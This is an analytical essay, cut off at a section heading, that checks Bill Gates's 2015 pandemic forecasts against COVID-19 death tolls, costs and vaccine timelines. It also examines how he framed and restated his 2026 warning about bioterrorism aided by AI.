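# Bill Gates's 2015 Pandemic Warning as a Precedent for His 2026 Warning about AI and Bioterrorism

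## What Gates said in 2015 and in 2026

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has spent much of his later career and fortune on global health. In March 2015, at the TED conference in Vancouver, he said that the world was not ready for its next epidemic. COVID-19 began to spread less than five years later. In his annual letter of 9 January 2026, he recalled that talk and said that he now considered bioterrorism aided by artificial intelligence a greater danger than a natural pandemic. Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease agent or toxin by a person or non-state group.

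When COVID-19 arrived, people went back to the talk. The World Economic Forum (2020) quoted its main lines that March in an article on the new disease. Gates recalled the talk himself in 2026, which gave readers a reason to take his new warning more seriously than one from somebody without that record. Whether it is a good reason depends first on what he said each time. He gave the first warning in an eight-minute talk and two articles, and the second in three sentences of a long letter.

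### The 2015 talk

*Bill Gates on a global epidemic* (Lashinsky, 2015) reported the talk in *Fortune* on 18 March 2015. At the time, Ebola, which spreads through contact with the sick and the dead, had killed about 10,000 people and was still circulating in Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia.

Gates (2015), in *The next outbreak?*, began by recalling that in his childhood people feared nuclear war more than any other disaster, and his family kept a barrel of canned food and water in the basement. He said the greatest risk of global catastrophe now looked different, and that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be "a highly infectious virus rather than a war". Governments had put huge sums into nuclear deterrents and very little into stopping epidemics.

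That central sentence is conditional. Gates ranked the possible causes of an enormous death toll but did not say that such a toll was coming or how likely it was.

He next said that the problem with the Ebola response was that "we didn't have a system at all," which he considered worse than having one that worked badly. No group of epidemiologists was ready to go and find out how far the disease had spread. Case reports came in on paper, went online late and were full of errors. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, organised volunteers well, but thousands of workers still reached the affected countries far too slowly, and a large epidemic would require hundreds of thousands. Nobody was responsible for looking into treatments or diagnostic tests. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, was funded to monitor epidemics but not to do this other work.

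Gates gave three reasons why Ebola had not killed far more people. Health workers had found patients and prevented further infections. The virus does not travel through the air, and most patients are too sick to leave their beds by the time they can infect others. It also reached few cities, which he put down to luck. He said another virus might leave infectious people well enough to board a plane or go to a market.

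Gates mentioned bioterrorism only once in the talk, when he said the source of such a virus could be a natural epidemic, "or it could be bioterrorism". He added that some things could make matters a thousand times worse. To give a sense of scale, he then described a model of an airborne virus like the influenza of 1918, which spread around the world very quickly and killed more than 30 million people.

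The second half of the talk was hopeful. Gates said mobile phones could carry information to and from the public, satellite maps could show where people were moving, and advances in biology should shorten the time it takes to make drugs and vaccines. But the world lacked preparedness, meaning capacity built before an outbreak to detect it, respond to it and develop treatments and vaccines. Gates took his model from the military, which has full-time soldiers, reserves that can add to their numbers, and a NATO unit that trains in war games and can deploy at short notice.

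Gates used that model to list what the world should build. He called for strong health systems in poor countries, where an outbreak would first be noticed, and a medical reserve corps of trained people ready to travel. The corps would work with armed forces, since soldiers can move fast, handle logistics and secure an area. He also wanted much more research on vaccines and diagnostics, as well as simulations, which he called "germ games"; the last American one was in 2001 and had not gone well. Gates admitted that he had no exact budget, but was sure the cost would be very modest compared with the harm. He cited a World Bank estimate that a worldwide flu epidemic would cut global wealth by more than $3 trillion. He concluded that there was no need to panic, but that "time is not on our side" and the world could be ready if it started at once.

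### Two articles in the same week

Gates made the same case in print. On 18 March, the *New York Times* ran his column *The Ebola Crisis Was Terrible. But Next Time Could Be Much Worse* (2015), and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published his article *The Next Epidemic* (2015) online. *In 2 Op-Eds And TED Talk, Bill Gates Outlines Steps*, a digest by the American health policy organisation KFF, covers both pieces and his TED talk. The US Senate Appropriations Committee hosts a much longer version of the journal article, also titled *The Next Epidemic* (2015). At thirteen pages, it is the fullest record of what he thought at the time.

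The articles differ from the talk in places, including on probability. In the journal's print edition of 9 April, Gates wrote that there was "a significant chance" of an epidemic of a disease substantially more infectious than Ebola within 20 years. This forecast has a deadline, 2035, and the talk contains nothing similar. But it gives no numerical probability. A reader could take "significant" to mean one chance in ten or two in three, and that choice affects how much credit Gates earns for the outcome.

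Elsewhere, the articles are more measured than the talk. On stage, Gates said that no system existed, but in the newspaper column he wrote that "we hardly have a system at all". In the long version of *The Next Epidemic*, he described a WHO network for outbreak alert and response as severely understaffed and underfunded. He also said on stage that nobody had tried treating Ebola patients with plasma from survivors' blood. According to the long article, doctors in West Africa had tried it on a few patients by the end of 2014, too few to show whether it worked.

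The long article also contains a good deal that a later reader can check and that the talk leaves out:

- Gates thought flu the likeliest known cause of a big epidemic, but said that the world might meet a pathogen nobody had seen before, as it had with SARS in 2003.
- He expected extreme demand for face masks and protective suits, and wanted an analysis of what to stockpile.
- He worried that democratic countries might be too slow to restrict the activities that spread disease.
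- Even the accelerated process for Ebola vaccines would need more than nine months, he wrote, and an unfamiliar pathogen would probably need at least another year of work.
- He pointed to treatments based on RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, as promising, and named the companies Moderna and CureVac.

Bioterrorism gets a short section near the end. Gates wrote that he had focused on natural epidemics, but that people could also cause one on purpose. Advances in biology were making this easier, and he expected it to become even easier over the next few decades. Everything he proposed against natural outbreaks would also help against deliberate ones. He referred readers to an essay on strategic bioterrorism by Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer. He also wrote that an epidemic, "from either natural causes or bioterrorism", was by far the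 most likely cause of more than 10 million deaths.

Part of Gates's 2026 warning dates back to 2015, when he already believed that technical progress would make biological weapons easier to obtain. The 2015 texts do not mention AI or suggest that a deliberate epidemic was more likely or worse than a natural one.

### The January 2026 letter

Most of Gates's 2026 letter, "The Year Ahead: Optimism with Footnotes", concerns matters other than AI and bioterrorism. *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026) reproduced the whole text in *Fortune*. Gates was most upset that deaths of children under five had risen in 2025, for the first time this century, from 4.6 million to 4.8 million. He organised the letter around three questions: whether a richer world would become more generous, whether it would spread the innovations that reduce inequality, and whether it would limit the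 disruption that AI causes as it accelerates.

Gates gave the warning under the third question. He first wrote that AI would change society more than anything else humans had made, and that he saw no upper limit to its intelligence. He then named "use of AI by bad actors" and disruption of the job market as two big challenges for the next decade. He added that both were real risks and that people needed to manage them better.

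Gates gave the first challenge one three-sentence paragraph, followed by four paragraphs on jobs. He recalled warning in his 2015 TED talk that "the world was not ready to handle a pandemic", and wrote that if the world had prepared properly for COVID-19, "the amount of human suffering would have been dramatically less". He then wrote that the world now faced a "greater risk" than a pandemic of natural origin: with the help of "open source AI tools", a group outside government might design a weapon for bioterrorism.

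That last sentence limits the claim to groups outside government and to open source AI. The first limit excludes state weapons programmes, which have historically had far more money and skilled staff than any terrorist organisation. "Open source" is Gates's name for what specialists usually call open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and watch for misuse, but once people have downloaded a copy, they can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

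"Design" covers only one step of an attack. A group that had designed a weapon would still have to make and release it, and Gates did not say how likely a group was to do so. "Greater risk" could mean that an attack is more probable than a natural pandemic, that it would kill more people, or that its probability multiplied by its harm is higher. Each claim calls for different evidence.

Gates gave no probability or date for such an attack, and no evidence that AI tools could do what he feared. He mentioned the next decade, but only in relation to misuse of AI in general. In 2015 he had been more specific, giving a threshold of 10 million deaths and, in the journal, a period of 20 years. The January letter would be hard to judge even in 2036. Ten years without an attack would not prove him wrong, since a real risk can fail to materialise, and an attack would not show that the risk had been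 greater than that of a natural pandemic. Brevity is reasonable in an annual letter to a general audience, but the three sentences do not establish his conclusion, so readers have to look elsewhere for evidence.

### The argument that joins the two warnings

Gates put his 2015 warning next to his 2026 one and left readers to infer the connection. With the missing steps filled in, the implied argument is roughly as follows. Each step needs its own test, and it makes sense to test them in order.

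1. In 2015 Gates warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic. The talk and the articles settle this.
2. He was right. To test this, one has to take his 2015 claims one at a time and compare them with what happened in COVID-19. For the death toll the best measure is excess deaths: deaths above the number expected had the pandemic not happened, whatever cause doctors recorded. Official counts miss people who died without a test, or because hospitals were full.
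3. The world did not heed him. This is a question about what governments and international bodies built, funded or neglected between 2015 and the end of 2019.
4. People suffered as a result. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been done differently. Nobody can observe the better-prepared world, so the test has to be indirect, for instance whether countries that were better prepared lost fewer people.
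5. A person who was right about one such danger deserves belief about the next. Gates left this step unstated. Its strength depends on how surprising the first success was, how many other people gave the same warning, and how far knowledge of one threat carries over to the other.
6. AI-aided bioterrorism is now a greater risk than a natural pandemic. Here the evidence has to be direct: first what AI systems add to the abilities of a would-be attacker, then how the two risks compare in numbers.
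7. So the world should heed this warning and prepare. Even if the first six steps hold only in part, action may be justified, and the test is to weigh the cost of answering a false alarm against the cost of ignoring a true one.

The first four steps concern the past, and only the fifth connects them to the sixth, so the first four could all be true and the sixth false. Someone who foresaw a pandemic in 2015 might be good at spotting neglected biological dangers, or might have repeated what epidemiologists had been telling each other for years.

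The paragraph can also be read more modestly, and this reading may be closer to what Gates meant. He did not write that he had been right. The second sentence is about the world's failure to prepare for a danger that people had pointed out, and the harm that followed. On this reading, COVID-19 is a lesson about neglect, and it hardly matters who gave the warning, so the argument no longer needs the fifth step. It keeps the sound general point that preparing early is better than suffering later, along with the assertion that this particular danger is real and large. But it then depends entirely on the sixth step, for which the letter offers no evidence. The reading that relies on Gates's record at least gives readers some reason to believe him before they have seen any evidence.

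The end of the letter fits the modest reading. Gates based his optimism on people's "ability to anticipate problems and prepare for them" and their capacity to care about each other.

### How Gates restated the warning during 2026

Gates was less worried in July 2023, when he called the risks of AI "real but manageable" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). His January paragraph was brief and calm compared with his statements over the rest of 2026, when he returned to the subject repeatedly.

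- 26 August. In an essay, Gates wrote that AI would make it easier to design a deadly new disease. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, listed emboldened criminals next to harm to children's development and the loss of jobs.

- 27 September. On the television programme *Meet the Press*, in words that Osmonbekov quoted, Gates said that AI was powerful enough "to drive events that cause a billion deaths". That is more than thirty times the toll he had given in 2015 for the influenza of 1918. He was speaking of people with ill intent using the latest AI tools, and the quoted sentence does not tie the figure to disease alone. It describes how bad an event could be and leaves open how likely it is.

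- 29 September. Gates told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that "we crossed the bio threshold early this year", as Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reported. By this he meant that small groups with the latest AI tools now had a power to design new pathogens that had once belonged only to nation states. In January he had written about what a group might do in future. Now he was asserting that the capability existed, which is a claim about the present that evidence can support or undermine. Osmonbekov also quoted him from this interview as saying that AI could help a bioterrorist "to kill hundreds of millions", a smaller figure than that of two days before.

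- 4 November. At a *Financial Times* summit on AI, Gates said that a biosecurity incident involving AI could do far more damage than COVID-19. 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the newspaper's coverage, adds that he was especially concerned about open models, because users can remove their safeguards and monitoring.

- 4 December. Gates published an open letter to the incoming US Congress. Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, proposed seven steps for lawmakers to begin in January 2027. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, listed among them a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. The seventh step, in the summary by Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, covers stronger cyber and biological defences and an early warning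 system that uses AI.

The December letter also differs from the January one in offering evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, reported that Gates cited a September publication by the AI company Anthropic, which described five cases in which people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases fit the January sentence only loosely. Claude is not an open-weight model, and one of the five users was redesigning toxins for a national programme, whereas Gates had warned about a non-government group.

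## Checking the 2015 claims against COVID-19

People who say that Gates predicted COVID-19 usually have one or two sentences of the talk in mind. The sentences that proved accurate are the easiest to remember in hindsight. A fairer way to check is to list every claim in the talk and the articles that events or records could contradict, and count the misses along with the hits.

The claims then need to be sorted by type, because each type calls for different evidence. Gates's remark that the last American "germ game" took place in 2001 is a factual claim that records from before the talk can confirm or refute, regardless of what happened in 2020. To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what outcome it predicts, by what date, under what conditions and with what probability. Gates often left out one of these, and filling the gap afterwards with whatever value suits COVID-19 would be too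 generous. Recommendations, such as his proposal for a medical reserve corps, cannot be true or false, but a reader can ask separately whether anyone followed them and whether that would have saved lives.

Gates said only that "you can have" a virus whose carriers feel well enough to board a plane, and in his newspaper column he gave flu as an example. He was describing something doctors already knew, although many people remember the remark as a forecast of COVID-19.

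| Claim in 2015 | Type | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| If anything kills over 10 million people in the next few decades, a virus is likelier than a war | Conditional forecast | 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths; estimates of the true toll run from 18 to 27 million | Supported so far, but not on reported deaths |
| "Significant chance" within 20 years of an epidemic much more infectious than Ebola | Forecast, vague probability | It came in under five years | Hit |
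| Epidemic far worse than Ebola in his lifetime: "well over 50%" | Forecast with a number | It came in under five years | Hit |
| A virus can spread through the air from people who feel well | Statement of fact | COVID-19 spread this way | True, and known in 2015 |
| A worldwide flu epidemic would cost over $3 trillion | Borrowed conditional estimate | Roughly $5 trillion of lost output in 2020 alone | Passed, though COVID-19 was not flu |
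| Flu is the likeliest known cause of a big epidemic | Forecast | A new coronavirus | Untested; he allowed for an unknown pathogen |
| A natural epidemic will most likely start in a poor country | Forecast | The first known cases were in Wuhan, China | Counts mildly against him |
| Masks and protective suits could see extreme demand | Forecast | Severe shortages in 2020 | Hit |
| A proven test could be ready at scale within weeks | Forecast | Designs in days, mass supply often in months | Half right |
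| A vaccine for an unfamiliar pathogen would take at least 21 months | Forecast | Under 11 months | Miss, too pessimistic |
| RNA could become a key tool against epidemics | Forecast | Two of the main vaccines used it | Hit |
| Adeno-associated virus could work very quickly | Forecast | No major COVID-19 vaccine used it | Miss |
| Nobody tried survivors' plasma against Ebola | Statement of fact | Doctors had tried it in 1995 and 2014 | False |
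| The last American germ game was in 2001 | Statement of fact | There were others in 2003 and 2005 | False |
| Ebola did not get into many urban areas | Statement of fact | It reached three capital cities | Misleading |

### The 10 million mark

Few events other than an epidemic could kill 10 million people. Route Fifty's *What Bill Gates Fears Most* (2018) quotes Gates as saying that even a nuclear weapon exploding in New York would not, and the threshold also rules out earthquakes and nearly all wars. But in a May 2015 interview with Vox, long extracts of which appear in ILRI's *What keeps Bill Gates up at night?*, Gates put the death toll at about 25 million for the First World War and 65 million for the Second. The flu of 1918 and HIV also each killed more than 10 million. With two wars and two epidemics above the threshold in a century, the historical record alone does not make an epidemic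 clearly more likely than a war. Gates also relied on a judgement about the future. *This is what keeps Bill Gates up at night* (Lorenzetti, 2015) quotes him from the same interview rating the chance of a nuclear war in his lifetime as "fairly low".

Whether COVID-19 passed the 10 million mark depends on whether one counts reported deaths or excess deaths. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, well short of the mark. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for the same period, more than twice the mark. For each reported death, there was nearly one additional death in 2020 and about nine by 2023. The ratio rose largely because countries had cut back on testing.

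The 22.1 million excess deaths include people whom the virus never infected, such as heart patients who could not get treatment, whereas Gates spoke of a virus killing people. But more than 12 million of those deaths would have to be indirect for the virus's own toll to fall below 10 million. *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (2025), from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), estimates that COVID-19 itself killed 18 million people from 2019 to 2023.

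The highest of the well-known estimates comes from The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll*, which gives a best estimate of excess deaths and a range with a 95% chance of containing the true figure. The magazine's estimate had reached 27 million by August 2024, according to text by the statistics site Our World in Data that Nadica (2024) reposted on a forum.

These totals differ by millions because much of the world does not record deaths well. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) reports that nearly a third of countries have never supplied data on causes of death. Modellers estimate the missing figures from what they know about similar places, and their choices affect the totals.

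Three estimates agree, though, that excess deaths worldwide passed 10 million during 2021, which is what matters for Gates's claim. WHO puts deaths in 2020 at 6.2% above the expected number and deaths in 2021 at 17.9% above it, or 10.4 million excess deaths in 2021. That implies about 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020 and about 14 million by the end of 2021. The Economist's figure for the same two years is about 15 million. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, an earlier IHME study, estimated 15.9 million, with a range from 14.7 to 17.2 million.

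IHME is not wholly independent of Gates, because his foundation funds some of its work. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) lists the foundation as the study's funder. The verdict would be the same without IHME's numbers, and its figure of 18 million is the lowest of the three long-run estimates.

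No war since 2015 has killed close to 10 million people, so the only event to pass that number was caused by a virus, the kind Gates had ranked as more likely. This supports his ranking but doesn't prove it, because if a virus and a war had been equally likely to kill 10 million people, the virus would still have come first about half the time. The "next few decades" are also far from over, and a nuclear war in the 2030s would weaken the evidence for his ranking.

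### The forecasts with a date or a number

The Gates article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave a 20-year window for "a substantially more infectious disease" than Ebola to appear. Epidemiologists often measure infectiousness by the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects when nothing limits the spread. The Vox article put it at two for Ebola, four for SARS and 18 for measles. Early estimates for COVID-19 were mostly between two and three, barely above Ebola. By that measure alone, the forecast would have narrowly failed in early 2020 and come true only with later, faster-spreading variants.

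But the reproduction number leaves out the difference Gates cared about. Unlike Ebola patients, people with COVID-19 often passed the disease on before they had symptoms, and it travelled through the air to strangers. Ebola infected fewer than 30,000 people in West Africa, while COVID-19 infected a large part of humanity. By any ordinary meaning of "more infectious", the forecast came true, 15 years before the end of the period it covered.

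How good the forecast was depends on the probability Gates had in mind, which he didn't give. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If "significant" meant one chance in ten, Gates scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, which is very poor. If it meant two in three, he scores 0.11, which is good.

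In the Vox interview, Gates told Klein that he rated the chance of "a widespread epidemic, far worse than Ebola, in my lifetime" at well over 50%. He was 59. Suppose he meant 70%, he expected to live another 25 years, and the danger was the same every year. The chance over 20 years is then 1 − 0.3^(20/25), or about 62%, and the Brier score is 0.15. If he meant only a little more than 50%, the chance over 20 years is about 43% and the score is 0.33. So he probably thought the chance over 20 years was near even. One of the two forecasts is about harm and the other about spread, but it would be odd for him to have thought one likely and the other remote.

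However, the threshold in the interview was low. Ebola had killed about 10,000 people, and the 2009 swine flu, which most people remember as mild, killed far more. Reported COVID-19 deaths alone were about 700 times the Ebola toll. The score does not measure how surprising such an epidemic should have been, which depends on base rates.

### The cost

On stage, Gates cited a World Bank figure of more than $3 trillion in lost global "wealth", but he probably meant output, the value of what the world produces in a year. In the long version of *The Next Epidemic*, he gave the figure alongside a World Bank projection that Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia would lose 12% of their gross domestic product in 2015 because of Ebola. He wrote that an equally costly global epidemic would come to more than $7 trillion. If he did mean wealth, the claim does badly, because household wealth, which is mostly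 property and shares, rose worldwide in 2020.

The world produced about $88 trillion of goods and services in 2019. Before the pandemic, forecasters expected output to grow by about 3% in 2020, but it shrank by about 3%. The gap, about 6% of 2019 output, was roughly $5 trillion, not counting later years in which economies stayed below their earlier path. That is above the $3 trillion figure and, for the first year at least, below the $7 trillion figure. Part of the loss came from government restrictions and part from people choosing to stay home, but checking a forecast of total cost doesn't require separating the two.

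### The simulation behind the talk

The map Gates showed on stage, which depicted more than 30 million deaths, came from the Institute for Disease Modeling. He had funded the underlying model to help eradicate polio, then had the modellers use it to simulate how a flu like the one in 1918 would spread through the modern world. He chose that flu because it was an extreme case. He told Vox that some flus spread very effectively and others kill many people, but only the 1918 virus had done both on a large scale, according to Phiêu Linh's partial transcript of the interview for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress.

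The modellers simulated how a virus of that kind would spread with present-day travel. They estimated that about 50 times as many people cross borders now as in 1918. The simulated virus reached nearly every urban centre in the world within 60 days. It killed about 28,600 people in the first month, 10.1 million within three months and more than 33 million within 250 days. Lashinsky gave the figure from the talk as 33.3 million.

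Thirty-three million deaths would be a smaller share of the world's population than the 1918 flu killed. Route Fifty put the 1918 toll at 50 to 100 million in a world of about 2 billion people, or between 2.5% and 5%. In a population of more than 7 billion, 33 million deaths is less than 0.5%.

Other modellers have reached both similar and much higher figures, all above 10 million. AIR Worldwide's *What the 1918 Flu Pandemic Can Teach Today's Insurers* reports between 21 and 33 million deaths. In that model, modern medicine cuts the share of patients who die by nearly 90%, while air travel raises mortality by 30% and an older population by 8%. Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* covered a higher estimate, which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought might still be optimistic because rich countries might not be as well protected as the researchers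 assumed. The estimated toll of a returning 1918 flu therefore depends heavily on how much modellers expect hospitals to help, and for whom.

COVID-19 resembled the simulation most in how fast it spread around the world. China reported the first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, and 114 countries had cases by the time WHO called the outbreak a pandemic 71 days later, on 11 March 2020. COVID-19 killed much more slowly, taking more than a year to cause the 10 million deaths that the simulated flu caused in three months. WHO estimates that COVID-19 killed 22.1 million people in four years, about two thirds as many as the simulated flu killed in eight months.

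Gates presented the simulation as what would happen if a flu like that of 1918 came back, and no such flu has. COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus that killed a smaller share of the people it infected than the 1918 flu had. Most of its victims were old, whereas the 1918 flu killed many young adults. Governments also closed schools and borders, and vaccines arrived within a year. Comparing death tolls cannot show how much of the difference came from the milder virus and how much from these defences, so it is a weak test of the model.

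Gates had also allowed for an unfamiliar pathogen, with SARS as his example. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed about 800, and its virus is closely related to the one that causes COVID-19. Gates did not predict a coronavirus, but an unfamiliar pathogen like SARS was much closer to what happened than the scenario he showed on screen.

### Plasma, germ games and urban areas

Gates was less reliable on facts that he could have checked before he spoke. On stage, for example, he said that nobody had treated Ebola patients with survivors' plasma, which contains antibodies against the virus. But his own long article mentions a few patients treated this way in West Africa in 2014, some in rich countries, and eight during a 1995 outbreak in Zaire. A trial in Guinea had also begun treating patients in February 2015, a month before the talk.

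He also expected too much of plasma, which the article gave "a reasonable chance of working for Ebola" and a good chance in future outbreaks. The Guinea trial compared 84 treated patients with earlier ones and found no significant improvement in survival. There is much stronger evidence that plasma did not reduce deaths from COVID-19. The British RECOVERY trial assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients at random to receive plasma or not, and 24% of each group died within 28 days.

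Gates's claim on stage that the last germ game took place in 2001 was also inaccurate. He was referring to Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise in which former officials and others played out a smallpox attack on the United States. But the American government simulated a release of plague in Chicago in May 2003, in an exercise called TOPOFF 2, and another in New Jersey in 2005. Also in 2005, former politicians in Washington played national leaders facing a smallpox attack in an exercise called Atlantic Storm. In the article, Gates made the narrower claim that Dark Winter was the last "serious" simulation, which is at least arguable.

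Organisers held more such exercises after the talk. Clade X, a 2018 exercise about a pandemic started by terrorists, resulted in 150 million simulated deaths in the first year without a countermeasure, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum held Event 201. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* describes its scenario as a new coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million within 18 months. COVID-19 appeared two months after the exercise and, on WHO's figures, had caused about 14 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Event 201's pathogen was closer to the real one than the 2015 simulation's, but its death toll was further off.

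Gates's remark that Ebola "didn't get into many urban areas" was misleading too. The disease had reached Conakry, Freetown and Monrovia, the capitals of the three countries, and Monrovia had a severe outbreak in 2014. In his article, he recalls the "dreadful feeling" he had when he heard that it had reached urban areas. He could fairly have said that Ebola missed the much larger cities of other countries, apart from a small outbreak in Lagos that Nigerian health workers contained.

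### Tests, supplies and vaccines

Gates's technical forecasts concern things that engineers and governments can control, and some were too optimistic while others were too pessimistic. He wrote that there was a good chance of producing a proven diagnostic test at scale within weeks. Scientists in Berlin had a workable test design by mid-January 2020, days after the virus's genome was published, but producing enough tests was harder. The first kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a faulty component, and people in many countries could not get tested for months.

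Gates was right that masks and protective suits might run short, but he planned for too small an epidemic. He wanted a list of the supplies needed to stop one that reached 10 million people. Confirmed COVID-19 cases passed 10 million in June 2020, and hundreds of millions more followed.

Gates was too pessimistic about how quickly a vaccine could be developed. He estimated that an Ebola vaccine would take more than nine months and that one for an unfamiliar pathogen would take at least a year longer, a total of 21 months or more. *Responding to Covid-19* (Gates, 2020) noted in February 2020 that scientists had sequenced the virus's genome and developed several promising vaccine candidates "in a matter of days". Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after the genome was published. The Event 201 scenario was also too pessimistic, ruling out any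 vaccine in the first year. In Gates's defence, the pathogen was not entirely unfamiliar, because researchers had spent years on vaccines against SARS and its relative MERS. He had also written that with enough money, and probably within a decade, the world could learn to design a vaccine and have it ready for manufacture in a few months. That was closer to what happened than his estimate for 2015.

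In his 2015 talk, Gates named only one vaccine technology, adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small, harmless virus that can carry genes into cells. None of the widely used COVID-19 vaccines relied on it. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines used adenoviruses, which are easily confused with AAV because of their similar name but belong to a different family.

The article was better on this point than the talk. In the article, Gates singled out RNA and named Moderna, whose RNA vaccine became one of the most important of the pandemic. CureVac, the other company he named, withdrew its first COVID-19 vaccine after it proved only about 48% effective in its main trial. Gates picked the right technology but expected a somewhat different use for it. He discussed RNA mainly as a drug that would get patients' bodies to make proteins such as antibodies.

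### The verdict by type

Gates did best on the broad forecasts. A very infectious new disease arrived well before his deadline, probably killed more than 10 million people, and cost more than the figure he quoted. These were also the forecasts that the widest range of outcomes would have satisfied. His specific forecasts about technology and timing were about as accurate as one would expect from a well-informed person guessing.

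Gates's least accurate claims were plain statements of fact, mostly made in the talk. His article, published the same day, contradicts the talk on plasma and is hard to reconcile with it on cities. These errors don't affect his main argument, since the world could be unready for a pandemic however many exercises it had held. But they suggest that his short public statements are less reliable than his long ones, and the warning in the January letter is much shorter than the talk.

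Several of the best-known lines cannot be scored. A high death toll does not prove Gates's claim that "we're not ready for the next epidemic," because a severe enough virus would kill many people even in a well-prepared world. Testing the claim requires a measure of readiness that is independent of the outcome. Gates gave no probability for the "things that would literally make things a thousand times worse." A thousand times the Ebola toll is 10 million deaths, and whether COVID-19 reached that number depends on whether one uses reported or excess deaths. He worried that democratic countries "might be too slow" to restrict daily life, but he named no country and set no standard of speed, so a reader could cite Britain, which closed down late, in his favor or New Zealand, which closed down early, against him. He also said preparedness would cost a "very modest" amount compared with the harm,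 but he had no budget for it, as he admitted at the time.

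## What was done after 2015, and whether more preparation would have saved lives

Gates wrote in the January letter that proper preparation would have made the suffering from COVID-19 "dramatically less", implying that the world did not prepare properly. Records from 2015 to 2019 are largely enough to check that. It is harder to tell whether preparation would have made a dramatic difference. Researchers and officials have studied this by comparing countries, investigating what went wrong and modelling what would have happened if vaccines had come sooner.

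### What existed by January 2020

In a 2015 journal article quoted by the business news site WRAL TechWire, Gates wrote that few countries had met their commitments under the International Health Regulations, which governments had agreed to after SARS so that each country could detect and contain outbreaks. Over the next five years, there was some activity on most of the measures listed in his talk, though seldom on the scale he had asked for.

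Health systems in poor countries came first on that list. In 2016 WHO began sending outside experts to score how well volunteering countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. About 100 countries had taken part by early 2021. The African Union opened its own Centres for Disease Control in 2017, and the United States promised 17 countries about $1 billion. These efforts found weaknesses faster than they fixed them. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (Maruta and Moyo, 2022) found that 42 African countries together reached only 40% on WHO's measures before COVID-19 arrived.

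WHO set up a single emergencies programme in 2016 and began certifying medical teams that governments and charities could send abroad. Britain created a small rapid support team. Gates had spoken of a medical reserve with hundreds of thousands of workers, and nothing close to that existed. A travelling reserve also needs places that can spare staff. China sent more than 40,000 health workers to Wuhan and the surrounding province in early 2020, when the rest of the country was fairly safe. A few weeks later nearly every country needed its own doctors at home, so even a full-sized reserve might have helped mainly at the start.

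The military part of the list saw the least progress. The United States had sent about 3,000 troops to Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, but nobody built a standing force for epidemics like the NATO unit Gates had described. In 2020 NATO's disaster centre, set up in 1998, passed on requests for masks and ventilators. Armies put up hospitals and moved supplies in their own countries, largely by improvising.

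Exercises were the item governments carried out most fully. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus (Exercise Alice), and then, in October, a flu pandemic (Exercise Cygnus). The health ministers of the G20 countries worked through an imaginary outbreak in 2017. From January to August 2019 American officials simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. After Event 201 that October, the organisers concluded that the world was "woefully unprepared", according to the World Economic Forum's *This is what Bill Gates had to say about epidemics*. That left about two months before the Covid-19 outbreak, too little time to do much about it. Britain had had more than three years since Exercise Alice, whose participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but in 2020 it still could not trace contacts on a large scale.

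Vaccine research made the most progress after 2015. In July 2015 three vaccine specialists proposed a global fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, and in January 2017 a group of governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). The Gates Foundation pledged $100 million of the first $460 million, and total commitments had passed $630 million by 2018. CEPI first chose Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS. The MERS work mattered most, because CEPI paid for an Oxford University vaccine that used the same adenovirus method as Oxford's later COVID-19 vaccine with AstraZeneca. The Gates Foundation also put money into Moderna in 2016 and BioNTech in 2019 for work on other diseases. At the end of February 2020, Gates wrote that CEPI was preparing up to eight COVID-19 vaccine candidates for trials. No comparable fund existed for diagnostic tests, which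 Gates had named alongside vaccines in his 2015 talk.

The warning was therefore not completely ignored, although Ebola itself probably did more than the talk to prompt governments to act. Some of the new interest faded quickly. The White House created an office for global health security after Ebola and dissolved it in 2018. That year Gates still considered pandemic preparedness an area where the world was making little progress. In his February 2020 article he asked for lists of trained people, lists of supplies and a shared database of cases, much as he had five years earlier, and said that budgets had to grow several times over.

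### Whether better-prepared countries lost fewer people

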